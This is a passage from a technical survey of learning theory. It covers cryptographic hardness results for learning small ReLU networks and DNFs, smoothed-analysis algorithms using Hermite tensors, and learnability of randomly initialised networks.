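Suppose an efficient algorithm learns DNFs whose number of terms grows with $n$, however slowly, and needs $N^2$ examples for inputs of $N$ bits. By the assumption, some predicate on a constant number $k$ of bits makes a generator with $n^3$ output bits secure. The inputs here have $kn$ bits, which is less than $n\log n$ for large $n$, so the generator supplies enough examples for the learner and at least $n$ more. For large $n$, the constant $2^k$ is also smaller than the number of terms the learner can handle.

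As in the earlier proofs, we run the learner on the encoded hyperedges, with the string's bits as labels, but hold out $n$ examples and check whether the predictor's error on them is below 1/5. This test distinguishes the generator's output, which a DNF fits, from random bits with an advantage above 1/3, contradicting the assumption.

The same argument applies to depth-2 networks, again with one ReLU neuron for each term, but here the output neuron needs no activation. Each term stands for a different pattern, and the seed bits of a hyperedge form only one pattern, so at most one term can be true. The outputs of the hidden neurons therefore already sum to 0 or 1. In the RSAT proof, several clauses in a bundle could be false at once, so the networks there needed a cut-off or a ReLU at the output.

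The inputs in this proof are encodings of random hyperedges. Their distribution does not depend on the seed, so it is already fixed before the weights are chosen. But it is not a standard distribution, because every slice of an input contains exactly one 0.

### Swapping hyperedges into ordinary inputs

A learner for a standard distribution may fail on encoded hyperedges, so whoever tests the string has to supply examples with the right distribution. Daniely and Vardi start with independent bits that are each 0 with probability $1/n$. A slice of $n$ such bits contains one 0 on average, and exactly one with probability about $1/e$, so the first $kn$ bits of an input encode a hyperedge with probability roughly $e^{-k}$. For $n=5$ and $k=3$, the exact figure is 3.3%.

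The examples come from the following procedure, called an example oracle:

1. Draw an input from the biased coin-flip distribution.
2. If its first $kn$ bits encode a hyperedge, replace them with the encoding of the next hyperedge from the given hypergraph, and use the corresponding bit of the string as the label.
3. Otherwise, leave the input as it is and label it 1.

The swap replaces one random hyperedge with another, so the inputs still have exactly the required distribution. If the string came from the generator, the labels must also fit a single DNF that outputs 1 on every input that encodes no hyperedge. The DNF therefore needs extra terms to detect a slice with two 0s, a slice with none, or two slices with a 0 in the same position. The small example needs 48 extra terms, and the general case needs fewer than $n^3$.

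Because of these terms, the theorem for biased coin flips is about networks with $n^\varepsilon$ hidden neurons, not an arbitrarily slowly growing number. Daniely and Vardi append irrelevant random coordinates to the input to make $n^3$ a small power of the dimension. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the inputs have $n^{31}$ coordinates, and the network uses only the first $kn$.

Most inputs now encode no hyperedge and have label 1. Always answering 1 is therefore wrong only on about half of the inputs that do encode one, an error of about $e^{-k}/2$. The proof shows that no efficient learner gets the error down to $1/n$, but it leaves open whether a learner can easily do better than guessing.

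For uniformly random bits, a shorter encoding avoids this weakness. It writes each position in a hyperedge in binary, using $\log n$ bits, so almost every string of $k\log n$ bits encodes a hyperedge. The exceptions are strings in which two of the $k$ positions coincide. With $n=1{,}024$ and $k=10$, the positions are all different about 96% of the time. However, this encoding needs an extra layer. The condition "this position is not 5" was a single bit before. In binary, 5 is 101, so the condition becomes "the first bit is 0, or the second is 1, or the third is 0". Each literal of the DNF thus becomes an "or" of several bits, which gives a circuit or network of depth 3.

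Depth-3 circuits on uniform bits are hard to learn even weakly, with any constant margin over random guessing. Daniely and Vardi used a similar argument to show that finite automata are hard to learn weakly on uniform inputs, answering a question Leonard Pitt posed in 1989. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) uses their method to prove the same for regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors.

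### From bits to Gaussian inputs

Checking whether a Gaussian number exceeds a cut-off $c$ turns it into a biased bit. Daniely and Vardi choose $c$ so that a standard Gaussian lies below it with probability $1/n$. For $n=1{,}000$, $c$ is about $-3.09$. The example oracle draws biased bits and swaps in a hyperedge where it can. It then replaces each bit with a Gaussian number conditioned to lie on the side of $c$ that matches the bit, and the resulting inputs are exactly Gaussian.

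The difficulty is that a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at $c$. It has to rise along a ramp, which Daniely and Vardi place between $c$ and $c+1/n^2$. If some coordinate lands on the ramp, the network sees a fraction instead of a bit, and its output depends on the seed in a way the oracle cannot compute. With enormous weights, the ramp could be so narrow that no learner would ever see such an input. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, note that hardness on Gaussian inputs is trivial to obtain in that case. Daniely and Vardi keep the weights polynomial and use the network

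$$\max\{0,\;A(z)-B(z)-C(z)\}.$$

Here $A$ is the network for the DNF, applied to the bits from the ramps, and its value is at most $2^k$. The penalty $B$ is 0 if the bits encode a hyperedge and at least $2^k$ otherwise. The penalty $C$ is at least $2^k$ if any coordinate lies on its ramp, and 0 if every coordinate is at least $1/n^2$ away from its ramp.

Only $A$ depends on the seed. Whenever the oracle cannot compute $A$, one of the penalties is large enough to make the output 0, so the oracle can return 0 without computing $A$. If a coordinate lies just beside its ramp, $A$ is still correct, and the oracle returns $\max\{0,y-C(z)\}$, where $y$ is the given bit. These cases are rare, because the probability that any of the $kn$ coordinates is on or beside its ramp is at most about $1.2k/n$.

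The ramps take up one layer, the terms of the DNF take up another, and the subtraction requires a ReLU at the output, so the network has depth 3 with an output activation.

### The 2021 results and what they mean for small networks

The table lists Daniely and Vardi's main theorems about networks. The last row relies on the XOR-MAJ assumption, and the others assume that for every power $s$ some local generator exists.

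| Depth | Output activation | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Bits, any distribution | Any growing number | No efficient learner |
| 2 | ReLU | Independent biased bits | $n^\varepsilon$ | No efficient learner |
| 3 | ReLU | Uniform bits | $n^\varepsilon$ | No efficient learner |
| 3 | ReLU | Standard Gaussian | $n^\varepsilon$ | No efficient learner |
| 2 | None | Bits, any distribution | Constant $k$ | Time at least of order $n^{\beta k}$ |

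The bound in the last row was the first for improper learning of networks with a constant number of hidden neurons. If Applebaum and Lovett's conjecture holds, $\beta$ can be 1/21. For $k=10$ the bound is then $n^{10/21}$, or about $n^{0.48}$, which is less than the time needed to read a single input. The bound exceeds $n$ only with more than 21 hidden neurons. For $k=100$ it is about $n^{4.76}$, or roughly $2\times10^{14}$ steps when $n=1{,}000$, ignoring constants.

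The value 1/21 comes from the cost of computing XOR-MAJ. By the conjecture, an XOR part of $k$ bits is secure for up to about $n^{k/5}$ output bits. To know the label, it is enough to count the 1s among the XOR bits and among the majority bits. For each possible count $i$ in the XOR part, the proof uses a condition that can fail only if the count really is $i$ and the label is 0. Such a condition is quadratic in the input, for example

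$$\ell\,(u-i)^2+\big(v-\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor\big)>0$$

for even $i$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two counts and $\ell$ is the number of majority bits. If $u\ne i$, the square outweighs the rest and the condition holds. If $u=i$, it holds exactly when the majority is 1, which is the correct label for an even count.

These conditions become linear only if the input lists all pairwise products of its coordinates. This squares the dimension and so halves the exponent, to $k/10$. Each condition takes two ReLU neurons, so the exponent is 1/20 of the number of neurons. Lowering 1/20 to 1/21 leaves room for lower-order terms.

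### Removing the output activation

The Gaussian construction needs the output ReLU to turn large penalties into a label of 0. Chen and colleagues found a way to do without it. They count only layers with an activation, so they describe Daniely and Vardi's network as having three hidden layers and their own as having two. By the convention used here, both networks have depth 3, but only Daniely and Vardi's has an output activation.

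Their construction starts from a different assumption, called learning with rounding (LWR). The secret is a vector $w$ of $n$ whole numbers modulo $q$, and the inputs $x$ are uniformly random vectors of the same kind. The label is

$$f_w(x)=\frac1p\Big\lfloor \frac pq\,\big(\langle w,x\rangle \bmod q\big)\Big\rceil,$$

where the brackets round to the nearest whole number and $p$ is smaller than $q$. For example, let $q=16$, $p=4$ and $w=(3,5)$. For $x=(7,10)$ the inner product is $21+50=71$, which is 7 modulo 16. A quarter of 7 is 1.75, which rounds to 2, so the label is 2/4. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such labels from random multiples of $1/p$ when $p$ and $q$ are polynomial in $n$.

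LWR resembles the learning with errors problem behind Regev's cryptosystem, but it uses rounding instead of random errors. The labels are therefore an exact function of the input, as realizable learning requires, and the inputs are uniform by definition. However, nobody had derived the hardness of this form of LWR from that of learning with errors for an unlimited number of examples.

The label depends on the input only through the integer $\langle w,x\rangle$, which takes polynomially many values. A depth-2 network without an output activation can compute any function of such an integer, because a sum of ReLUs can equal any continuous piecewise linear function of one variable on a bounded interval. Writing the entries of $x$ in binary then shows that depth-2 networks are hard to learn on uniformly random bits. Daniely and Vardi's earlier hardness proof for this distribution needed depth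 3.

For Gaussian inputs, the network again has to turn each coordinate into a whole number with steep ramps, and its output must be predictable whenever a coordinate lies on a ramp. Suppose that $s_j$ is 1 if coordinate $j$ is on a ramp and 0 if it is well away from one. For two coordinates and any function $\psi$, the combination

$$\psi(s_1,s_2)-\psi(1,s_2)-\psi(s_1,1)+\psi(1,1)$$

is 0 whenever $s_1$ or $s_2$ is 1, since the terms cancel in pairs. If $\psi$ is a sum of ReLUs, the whole combination is too, so the cancellation takes place inside the hidden layer and the output neuron only has to add. The network contains such a combination for every possible value of $\langle w,x\rangle$, and each is 0 unless the inner product has that value.

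For $d$ coordinates, the full formula would have $2^d$ terms. Chen and colleagues shorten it by ignoring inputs with more than $m$ coordinates on ramps, where $m$ grows very slowly with $d$. Such inputs are so rare that an efficient learner will almost certainly never see one. The shortened formula has about $d^{m}$ terms, which is still slightly more than polynomial, so they pad the input to $d'=d^m$ coordinates to make the formula's size polynomial in the new dimension. This requires assuming that LWR is hard even for algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time.

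The theorem rules out efficient learning only to very high accuracy. In this construction the network outputs exactly 0 unless some coordinate is on or beside a ramp, which happens with probability less than $1/d'^9$. Always answering 0 is therefore an excellent predictor by any practical standard, and the hard part is predicting the labels on a tiny fraction of inputs. The hardness result for uniform bits does not have this weakness, because it rules out efficiently reaching even a small constant loss.

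### Learners that ask for averages or for labels

The same construction gives a lower bound for SQ algorithms that needs no assumption. Earlier bounds for noise-free networks covered only correlational queries, which return the average of the label times some function of the input. Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had given a reason to doubt that a general bound was possible by showing that a few artificial queries suffice to identify the target if any two functions in the class almost never agree. Their argument doesn't apply to the networks of Chen and colleagues, because any two of those networks agree on a substantial share of inputs.

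Their proof replaces the LWR function with a parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. A parity also depends only on a single whole number, the count of 1s in the subset, and SQ algorithms were already known to need exponentially many queries to learn parities. Chen and colleagues conclude that, to learn depth-3 networks with no output activation to a loss of $1/\text{poly}(d)$ on Gaussian inputs, an SQ algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or answers of more than polynomial precision. The SQ model covers most methods with proven guarantees, including noisy gradient descent, but Daniely and Vardi point out that it does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples.

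Chen and colleagues consider the parity version somewhat unconvincing, because other algorithms can learn those networks. One can keep only the examples that reveal a clean parity label and then apply Gaussian elimination. They therefore give another proof with LWR functions, for which no such algorithm is known.

A more powerful learner can ask for the label of any input it chooses. Such a learner can efficiently learn networks with one hidden layer on Gaussian inputs. For deeper networks, Chen and colleagues prove hardness using pseudorandom functions, whose values look random even to someone who chooses the points at which to see them. If a network with $L$ hidden layers can compute such a function on bits, then networks with $L+2$ activated layers are hard to learn from queries, even to a loss of 1/16.

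This proof uses Daniely and Vardi's construction with the output ReLU and the cut-off set to 0. When the learner queries the label of a real vector, one can answer by looking up the pseudorandom function at the vector's signs, subtracting the penalty and applying the ReLU. Known pseudorandom functions based on decisional Diffie–Hellman, a standard cryptographic assumption, give hardness for six activated layers, while those based on learning with errors require some larger constant number of layers.

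Chen and colleagues also explain why their results are compatible with an earlier algorithm by three of them. On Gaussian inputs, it learns ReLU networks of any depth with $k$ neurons to error $\varepsilon$ in time $g(k,\varepsilon)\cdot\text{poly}(d)$, for some function $g$. The hard networks have biases, which the algorithm does not allow, and their size grows with the dimension, whereas the algorithm runs in polynomial time only if $k$ stays small. The exponent of $d$ in its running time does not depend on $k$, which would be impossible if the adversary chose the inputs, by the bound $n^{\beta k}$.

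### Later results

In *Information Loss Is All You Need* (November 2026), Qian replaced the LWR assumption with the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. The new function takes a block of inner products with the secret, combines them in a fixed way, divides by $q$, rounds down and adds up the results modulo $q$. A network with two hidden layers and no output activation can compute it, using one layer for the rounding and the other for the final reduction modulo $q$. If no quantum algorithm can efficiently approximate short vectors in every lattice, no efficient learner, classical or quantum, reaches a loss of 1/100 on such networks from ordinary labelled examples.

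The inputs are uniform on a finite grid of whole numbers, so this theorem does not replace the one for Gaussian inputs. It also needs networks with one more hidden layer than the LWR result for uniform bits. But a single choice of parameters works for every polynomial number of examples, which no reduction to LWR with a polynomial modulus had achieved. The parameters are far from practical, since the number of inner products in a block grows like the 160th power of the length of the secret. A Lean proof covers the reduction from lattice problems to the pseudorandomness of the labels.

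Hardness results are more limited for depth-2 networks without an output activation when the inputs are Gaussian. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that these networks are hard to learn if the labels contain a polynomially small amount of Gaussian noise, assuming that a continuous version of learning with errors is hard. For labels without noise, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unknown whether even sums of ReLUs with positive output weights could be learned in polynomial time. Zheng's *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for these sums when the neurons have no biases, and *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) studies the same kind of network.

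## Noise added to the weights: where depth 2 and depth 3 part

In the hard networks of the previous section, the adversary sets every weight exactly, and some of the weights encode a secret seed. With Gaussian inputs, a small random change to the weights makes such networks easy to learn if they have one hidden layer and no activation at the output, but not if they have two hidden layers and a ReLU at the output.

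### Smoothed networks and degenerate weights

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is usually fast, even though it is very slow on some specially built instances. For neural networks, the choices come in this order:

1. The adversary picks all the weights and biases, with absolute values up to some bound $B$, and a noise level $\tau$.
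2. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ changes every weight and bias.
3. The learner receives examples labelled by the noisy network, with inputs from a fixed distribution such as a standard Gaussian. With probability at least 3/4 over the noise and its own randomness, it must reach a loss of at most $\varepsilon$.

The learner's running time may grow polynomially with $1/\tau$, $B$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the network. The noise can be very small, but the learner gets more time as the noise shrinks.

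Noise removes exact coincidences between weights. Suppose two hidden neurons with two inputs both have the weights $(1,1)$. Their weight matrix maps the vector $(1,-1)$ to zero, so its smallest singular value (the smallest factor by which it stretches any vector) is 0. After a little noise, the weights might be $(1.01,\,0.98)$ and $(0.99,\,1.03)$, which gives a smallest singular value of about 0.035. A weight matrix is non-degenerate if its smallest singular value is at least $1/\text{poly}(d)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

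Adding noise to a matrix almost always makes it non-degenerate. Sankar, Spielman and Teng proved that if one adds noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to any $d\times d$ matrix, the probability that the resulting matrix has a smallest singular value of $\tau/d$ or less is at most $2.35/\sqrt d$, which is about 2.4% for $d=10{,}000$. An efficient learner for all non-degenerate networks would therefore also succeed on most smoothed networks.

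### Finding the hidden neurons from averages

Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for Gaussian inputs and networks of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\max\{0,\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i\},$$

where the $w_i$ have length 1 and form a non-degenerate matrix. The output weights $a_i$ may have either sign, and the output neuron has no activation.

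The algorithm averages the labels multiplied by Hermite polynomials, which are the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs. Those of order $r$ form an array $\mathrm{He}_r(x)$ with $r$ indices, also called a tensor. For $r=2$, the entry in row $j$ and column $l$ is $x_jx_l$, minus 1 if $j=l$. For every $r\ge2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\mathrm{He}_r(x)\big]=\frac{(-1)^r}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\mathrm{He}_{r-2}(b_i)\,e^{-b_i^2/2}\;w_i^{\otimes r},$$

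where $w^{\otimes r}$ is the array of all products of $r$ entries of $w$. Each hidden neuron contributes one term, so the learner has to split the sum into its terms.

With $r=2$ this is impossible in general. The sum $w_1w_1^\top+w_2w_2^\top$ is the identity matrix for any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, so the matrix does not reveal which two they are. From order 3 on, the terms are unique if the $w_i$ are linearly independent, and a method known as Jennrich's algorithm finds them. Take $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and suppose the tensor is $w_1^{\otimes3}+w_2^{\otimes3}$. Multiplying it along one index by a vector $u$ gives the matrix $\sum_i\langle w_i,u\rangle w_iw_i^\top$. For $u=(1,0)$ and $u=(1,1)$ the results are

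$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.216&0.288\\0.288&0.384\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1.504&0.672\\0.672&0.896\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3/7\\0&3/7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Up to scaling, the eigenvectors of $AB^{-1}$ are the hidden directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ were parallel, $B$ would have no inverse. If they were nearly parallel, small errors in the estimated averages would cause large errors in $B^{-1}$. This is why the number of examples needed grows with the inverse of the smallest singular value.

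A neuron's term can vanish from a tensor, depending on its bias. At order 3 the factor $\mathrm{He}_1(b)=b$ is zero for a neuron without a bias, and at order 4 the factor $\mathrm{He}_2(b)=b^2-1$ is zero for a bias of 1 or −1. No bias makes both factors zero, so Awasthi and colleagues decompose both tensors and combine the directions they find. The ratio of a neuron's coefficients at orders 3 and 2 then gives its bias.

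Each direction is known only up to sign. Since $\max\{0,z\}-\max\{0,-z\}=z$, reversing a neuron changes the network only by a linear function. If the $w_i$ are linearly independent, the order-1 average determines the signs. Otherwise the signs can be impossible to determine. For example, three neurons in the plane with directions 120° apart, no biases and equal output weights compute the same function when all three are reversed, because their directions sum to zero.

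Neurons with very large biases are also impossible to recover individually. Such a neuron is either active on practically all inputs, and so linear on them, or silent on practically all of them. The algorithm replaces all of these neurons with one linear function, so the network it returns needs at most two extra neurons.

With higher-order tensors, the same approach works even when there are more neurons than inputs. It requires only that the arrays $w_i^{\otimes\ell}$ be linearly independent for some constant $\ell$, and a little noise makes this very likely if $m\le0.99\binom{d+\ell-1}{\ell}$. For 100 inputs and $\ell=2$, that allows 4,999 hidden neurons. The smoothed version of the theorem therefore covers networks whose number of neurons is any fixed power of $d$, though the exponent in the running time grows with $\ell$.

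### Learning without a condition on the weights

A learner that only has to predict well doesn't need to recover the weights. If two neurons with positive output weights point in almost the same direction, one neuron can replace both. *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2020) points out that algorithms for recovering the weights take longer as the weight matrix gets closer to degenerate, but that accurate prediction requires no assumption about the matrix.

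Output weights of both signs are harder to deal with, since neurons can then cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, give the example

$$\max\{0,\langle u,x\rangle\}+\max\{0,\langle v,x\rangle\}-\max\{0,\langle u+v,x\rangle\},$$

which is 0 unless $\langle u,x\rangle$ and $\langle v,x\rangle$ have opposite signs. If the angle between $u$ and $v$ is 1°, this happens for only one Gaussian input in 180, and for smaller angles it is rarer still. A learner may never see a nonzero label, so nobody can guarantee a small error relative to the size of such a function. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore limit the sum of the absolute output weights to 1 and require a small absolute error.

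Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, found the first algorithm for output weights of both signs that runs in polynomial time for every constant number of neurons. It treats nearby neurons as one. *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (2023) lowered the exponent to order $m^2$, and Diakonikolas and Kane lowered it to order $m$. Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm uses the Hermite tensors to find a small subspace that contains nearly all the information about the labels, then fits a polynomial on that subspace. It needs tensors of order proportional to $m$, and a tensor of order 10 for 100 inputs has $10^{20}$ entries. Earlier work showed that algorithms limited to correlational queries need time $d^{\Omega(m)}$, so they can't do much better.

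When all the output weights are positive, learning takes much less computation. The table compares the algorithms for Gaussian inputs. Only the one by Awasthi and colleagues handles biases.

| Algorithm | Output weights | Condition on hidden weights | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, 2021 | Either sign | Non-degenerate | Polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Either sign | None | $(d/\varepsilon)^{m^{O(\log^2 m)}}$ |
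| *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* | Either sign | None | $(dm/\varepsilon)^{O(m^2)}$ |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023 | Either sign | None | $(dm/\varepsilon)^{O(m)}$ |
| *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* | Positive | None | $\text{poly}(dm/\varepsilon)+(m/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2 m)}$ |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024 | Positive | None | $\text{poly}(d,m)\cdot2^{\text{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
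| *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, 2026 | Positive | None | $\text{poly}(d,m,1/\varepsilon)$ |

The 2024 result comes from Diakonikolas and Kane's *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*. Tensors of growing order are too large to write down in polynomial time, so the algorithm computes a short description that suffices to estimate their inner products with other tensors. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed error $\varepsilon$ but grows exponentially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

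The algorithm of October 2026 removes this last obstacle. Because $\max\{0,z\}=\frac z2+\frac{|z|}2$, it can subtract the linear part of the network and work with a sum of absolute values, where the signs of the directions no longer matter. It then draws a random vector $u$ and uses the labels to estimate the matrix

$$\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,|\langle w_i,u\rangle|^{2p}\,w_iw_i^\top.$$

If $u$ has inner product 0.4 with one hidden direction and 0.2 with the others, then with $2p=10$ the first direction gets a weight 1,024 times as large as each of the others, apart from the factors $a_i$. The matrix's main eigenvector then points almost exactly along that direction. Hidden directions close to it strengthen the effect, because all the $a_i$ are positive and so no terms cancel. The vectors $u$ have complex entries, which keeps the estimation errors small enough for the algorithm to run in polynomial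 time. With real vectors, the same analysis gives only a quasi-polynomial bound.

Trying many vectors $u$ produces a list of candidates that includes a rough match for every neuron that matters. The algorithm then repeatedly refines the candidates, discards those with no hidden direction nearby, and keeps one from each cluster. Each round shrinks the angles between the candidates and the hidden directions by a constant factor, so about $\log(m/\varepsilon)$ rounds suffice. Finally, a regression finds the coefficients of the absolute values, and the predictor is a linear function plus at most $m$ of these terms.

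The four authors developed these ideas over more than two years and used OpenAI's GPT models to audit the proofs, simplify some statements and improve the presentation. Zheng's algorithm for the same networks, also from October 2026, has a version that handles labels no positive network fits. Beyond the unavoidable noise in the labels, its loss is at most about $m^3\log^{9/2}(m/\varepsilon)$ times that of the best positive network, plus $\varepsilon$.

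For networks without biases whose output weights have both signs, no fully polynomial algorithm is known, and none has been ruled out. The 2026 algorithm uses only correlations, so the lower bound for such methods prevents a direct extension. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* proves hardness for networks with biases and slightly noisy labels. Each of these networks computes a periodic function of a single inner product $\langle w,x\rangle$, so all its hidden neurons, slightly more than $\sqrt{d\log d}$ of them, have parallel weight vectors and differ mainly in their biases. Noise in the weights would give the neurons different directions, and the smoothed theorem of Awasthi and colleagues would then apply, at least when the labels are exact. The hardness of these networks therefore seems to depend on their weight vectors being exactly parallel.

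### Depth 3 stays hard

Assuming, as in 2021, that suitable local pseudorandom generators exist, Daniely and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that noise doesn't also help with deeper networks. No efficient algorithm can learn smoothed depth-3 networks with a ReLU at the output on Gaussian inputs. Non-degenerate weight matrices therefore don't make these networks efficiently learnable either.

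As before, the proof uses a learner to test whether a string came from the generator. The tester must supply examples that fit some network exactly, and this network now has noise in its weights. The tester draws the noise itself, but it has no access to the weights that depend on the seed. In the 2021 construction, a label of 1 came directly from neurons with such weights. With noise, the output might be 1.02 instead, and the exact value would depend on the seed, so the tester could not compute it.

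The new construction makes sure that the network never outputs such a value. It has the form

$$\max\{0,\;1-N_1(z)-N_2(z)-N_3(z)\},$$

where each $N_j$ is a sum of ReLU neurons in the second hidden layer. The neurons in $N_1$ stand for the terms of the DNF that computes the generator's output bit, and only their incoming weights depend on the seed. Those in $N_2$ switch on if the input does not encode a hyperedge, the list of seed positions that determines one output bit. Those in $N_3$ switch on if a coordinate lies on one of the steep ramps that turn Gaussian numbers into bits.

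Each neuron in $N_1$ has a safety margin. For the seven-bit term in the earlier example, the old neuron's sum is 1 if the term is true and at most 0 if it is false. Noise could make a false term's sum positive and switch the neuron on by mistake. The new neuron multiplies the sum of the bits by 3 and subtracts 19, which gives 2 if the term is true and at most −1 if it is false. If noise changes the result by at most 1/2, a true term still gives at least 1.5 and a false one at most −0.5. A neuron that should be off then outputs exactly 0, so the noise in its weights does not affect the label.

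The output ReLU hides the noise in the neurons that are on. Suppose that noise changes no weight or bias by more than 0.1. The output neuron then has a bias $\hat b$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and incoming weights between −1.1 and −0.9. If at least one neuron in the second hidden layer is on with a value of 1.5 or more, the output neuron receives at most

$$1.1-0.9\cdot1.5=-0.25,$$

and the label is exactly 0. If all of them are off, the label is exactly $\hat b$. The tester knows $\hat b$, because it drew the noise for this bias. For an input that encodes a hyperedge and has no coordinate on or near a ramp, it returns $\hat b$ when the given bit is 0 and 0 when the bit is 1. It never has to compute anything that depends on the seed.

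When a coordinate lies just beside a ramp, neurons in $N_3$ may be partly on, so this case needs separate treatment. If the given bit is 1, the label is still 0. If the bit is 0, all the neurons that depend on the seed are off, and the tester can compute the effect of $N_3$ exactly.

### How much noise the proof allows

The proof works for noise of size $\tau = 1/\text{poly}(n)$, where $n$ is the length of the seed and the network has $n^2$ inputs. Daniely and colleagues don't give a specific power, but a rough calculation shows that $\tau$ must be well below $1/n^3$. Each ramp is the difference of two ReLU neurons, multiplied by $n^2$. A Gaussian input with $n^2$ coordinates has a norm of about $n$, so noise in the incoming weights shifts each neuron's sum by about $\tau n$ and the ramp's output by about $\tau n^3$. With 10,000 inputs, $1/n^3$ is one millionth, while the nonzero weights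 into the ramp neurons are 1.

This is enough for the theorem, because the definition lets the adversary choose $\tau$ and requires a running time polynomial in $1/\tau$. The depth-2 algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues meets the same requirement, so the comparison between the depths is fair. But the theorem does not show that networks stay hard to learn when the noise is comparable in size to the weights, and fully random weights are a separate problem.

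Like the 2021 theorem for biased coin flips, this one shows only that learning to high accuracy is hard. Inputs that encode a hyperedge are so rare that always answering 0 already gives a small loss, and the proof rules out only efficient learners that reach a loss of $1/n$.

Daniely and colleagues extend the result to non-degenerate weights by adding neurons that are always off, which makes both weight matrices between the inputs and the second hidden layer square. Noise then makes both matrices non-degenerate with high probability, by a theorem of Sankar, Spielman and Teng. A learner for non-degenerate networks would therefore learn the noisy networks and break the generator. The hardness result also holds for deeper networks, including depth-4 networks with no activation at the output.

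### Depth 2 with noisy coin flips

At depth 2, the positive result of Awasthi and colleagues relies on Gaussian inputs. Daniely and colleagues asked whether a weaker condition would be enough, that the inputs, like the weights, contain some noise. In their second theorem, each of the $d$ input coordinates is a bit that equals 0 with probability $1/\sqrt d$, or 1% for $d=10{,}000$. Small Gaussian noise is then added to every coordinate, weight and bias. Under the same assumption about local generators, no efficient algorithm can then learn depth-2 networks with a ReLU at the output.

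The construction is the same, except that it needs no ramps, which saves one layer. The inputs are close to 0 or 1, so the first layer of weights can feed them directly into the neurons for the DNF terms and the hyperedge checks. The safety margin must cover both kinds of noise, and Daniely and colleagues allow each to shift a neuron's input by at most 1/4. The tester determines the label from the original bits and then adds the noise to the input.

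These inputs have a continuous distribution, but they lie in tight clusters around bit strings. A Gaussian has no such clusters, so requiring some noise in the inputs is a much weaker condition than requiring Gaussian inputs.

### The gap left by the output activation

The positive and negative results differ in output activation as well as depth. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm is for networks without an output activation, while both hardness theorems require one. An output ReLU disrupts the algorithm because the label is no longer a sum over hidden neurons, and the Hermite averages no longer split into one term per neuron.

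In 2023, Daniely and colleagues listed the cases in between as open. With Gaussian inputs and non-degenerate weights, these were depth-2 networks with an output activation and depth-3 networks without one. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved a hardness result for depth-3 networks without an output activation, but it does not settle the second case because the adversary can set the weights exactly. With both the weights and the inputs smoothed, the open case was depth-2 networks without an output activation.

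## Random weights, with inputs fixed before the weights are drawn

The noise in the previous section can be tiny compared with the weights, so it leaves most of the adversary's design in place. In early 2023 Daniely and colleagues also raised the question of networks with entirely random weights. A few months later, *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns such networks at any constant depth and to any constant error. An adversary may choose the input distribution, but must do so before the weights are drawn.

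### The theorem

The choices come in this order:

1. The adversary picks any distribution over inputs with $d$ coordinates and norm $\sqrt d$.
2. A random draw determines the weights by Xavier initialisation, so the weights into a neuron with $m$ inputs are independent Gaussians with variance $1/m$.
3. The learner receives examples labelled by the resulting network.

The activation $\sigma$ is normalised so that $\sigma(Z)^2$ has mean 1 for a standard Gaussian $Z$, which keeps the values inside the network roughly the same size from layer to layer. The normalised ReLU is $\sigma(z)=\sqrt2\max\{0,z\}$, which has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$.

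> For every constant depth and every constant $\varepsilon>0$, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that learns random Xavier networks up to an additive error of $\varepsilon$, on every input distribution on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$.

The error here is an average over the draw of the weights as well as over the inputs. Some networks may therefore be much harder than others, but at most one in ten can have an error above $10\varepsilon$. The running time and the number of examples are both

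$$\bar d^{\,\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)},$$

where $\bar d$ is the size of the network. Such an algorithm is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme. It takes polynomial time for each fixed $\varepsilon$, but the power rises as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

### A random network with one hidden layer is nearly a polynomial

The proof shows that a random network is close to a polynomial of low degree. The simplest case is a depth-2 network without an output activation,

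$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle).$$

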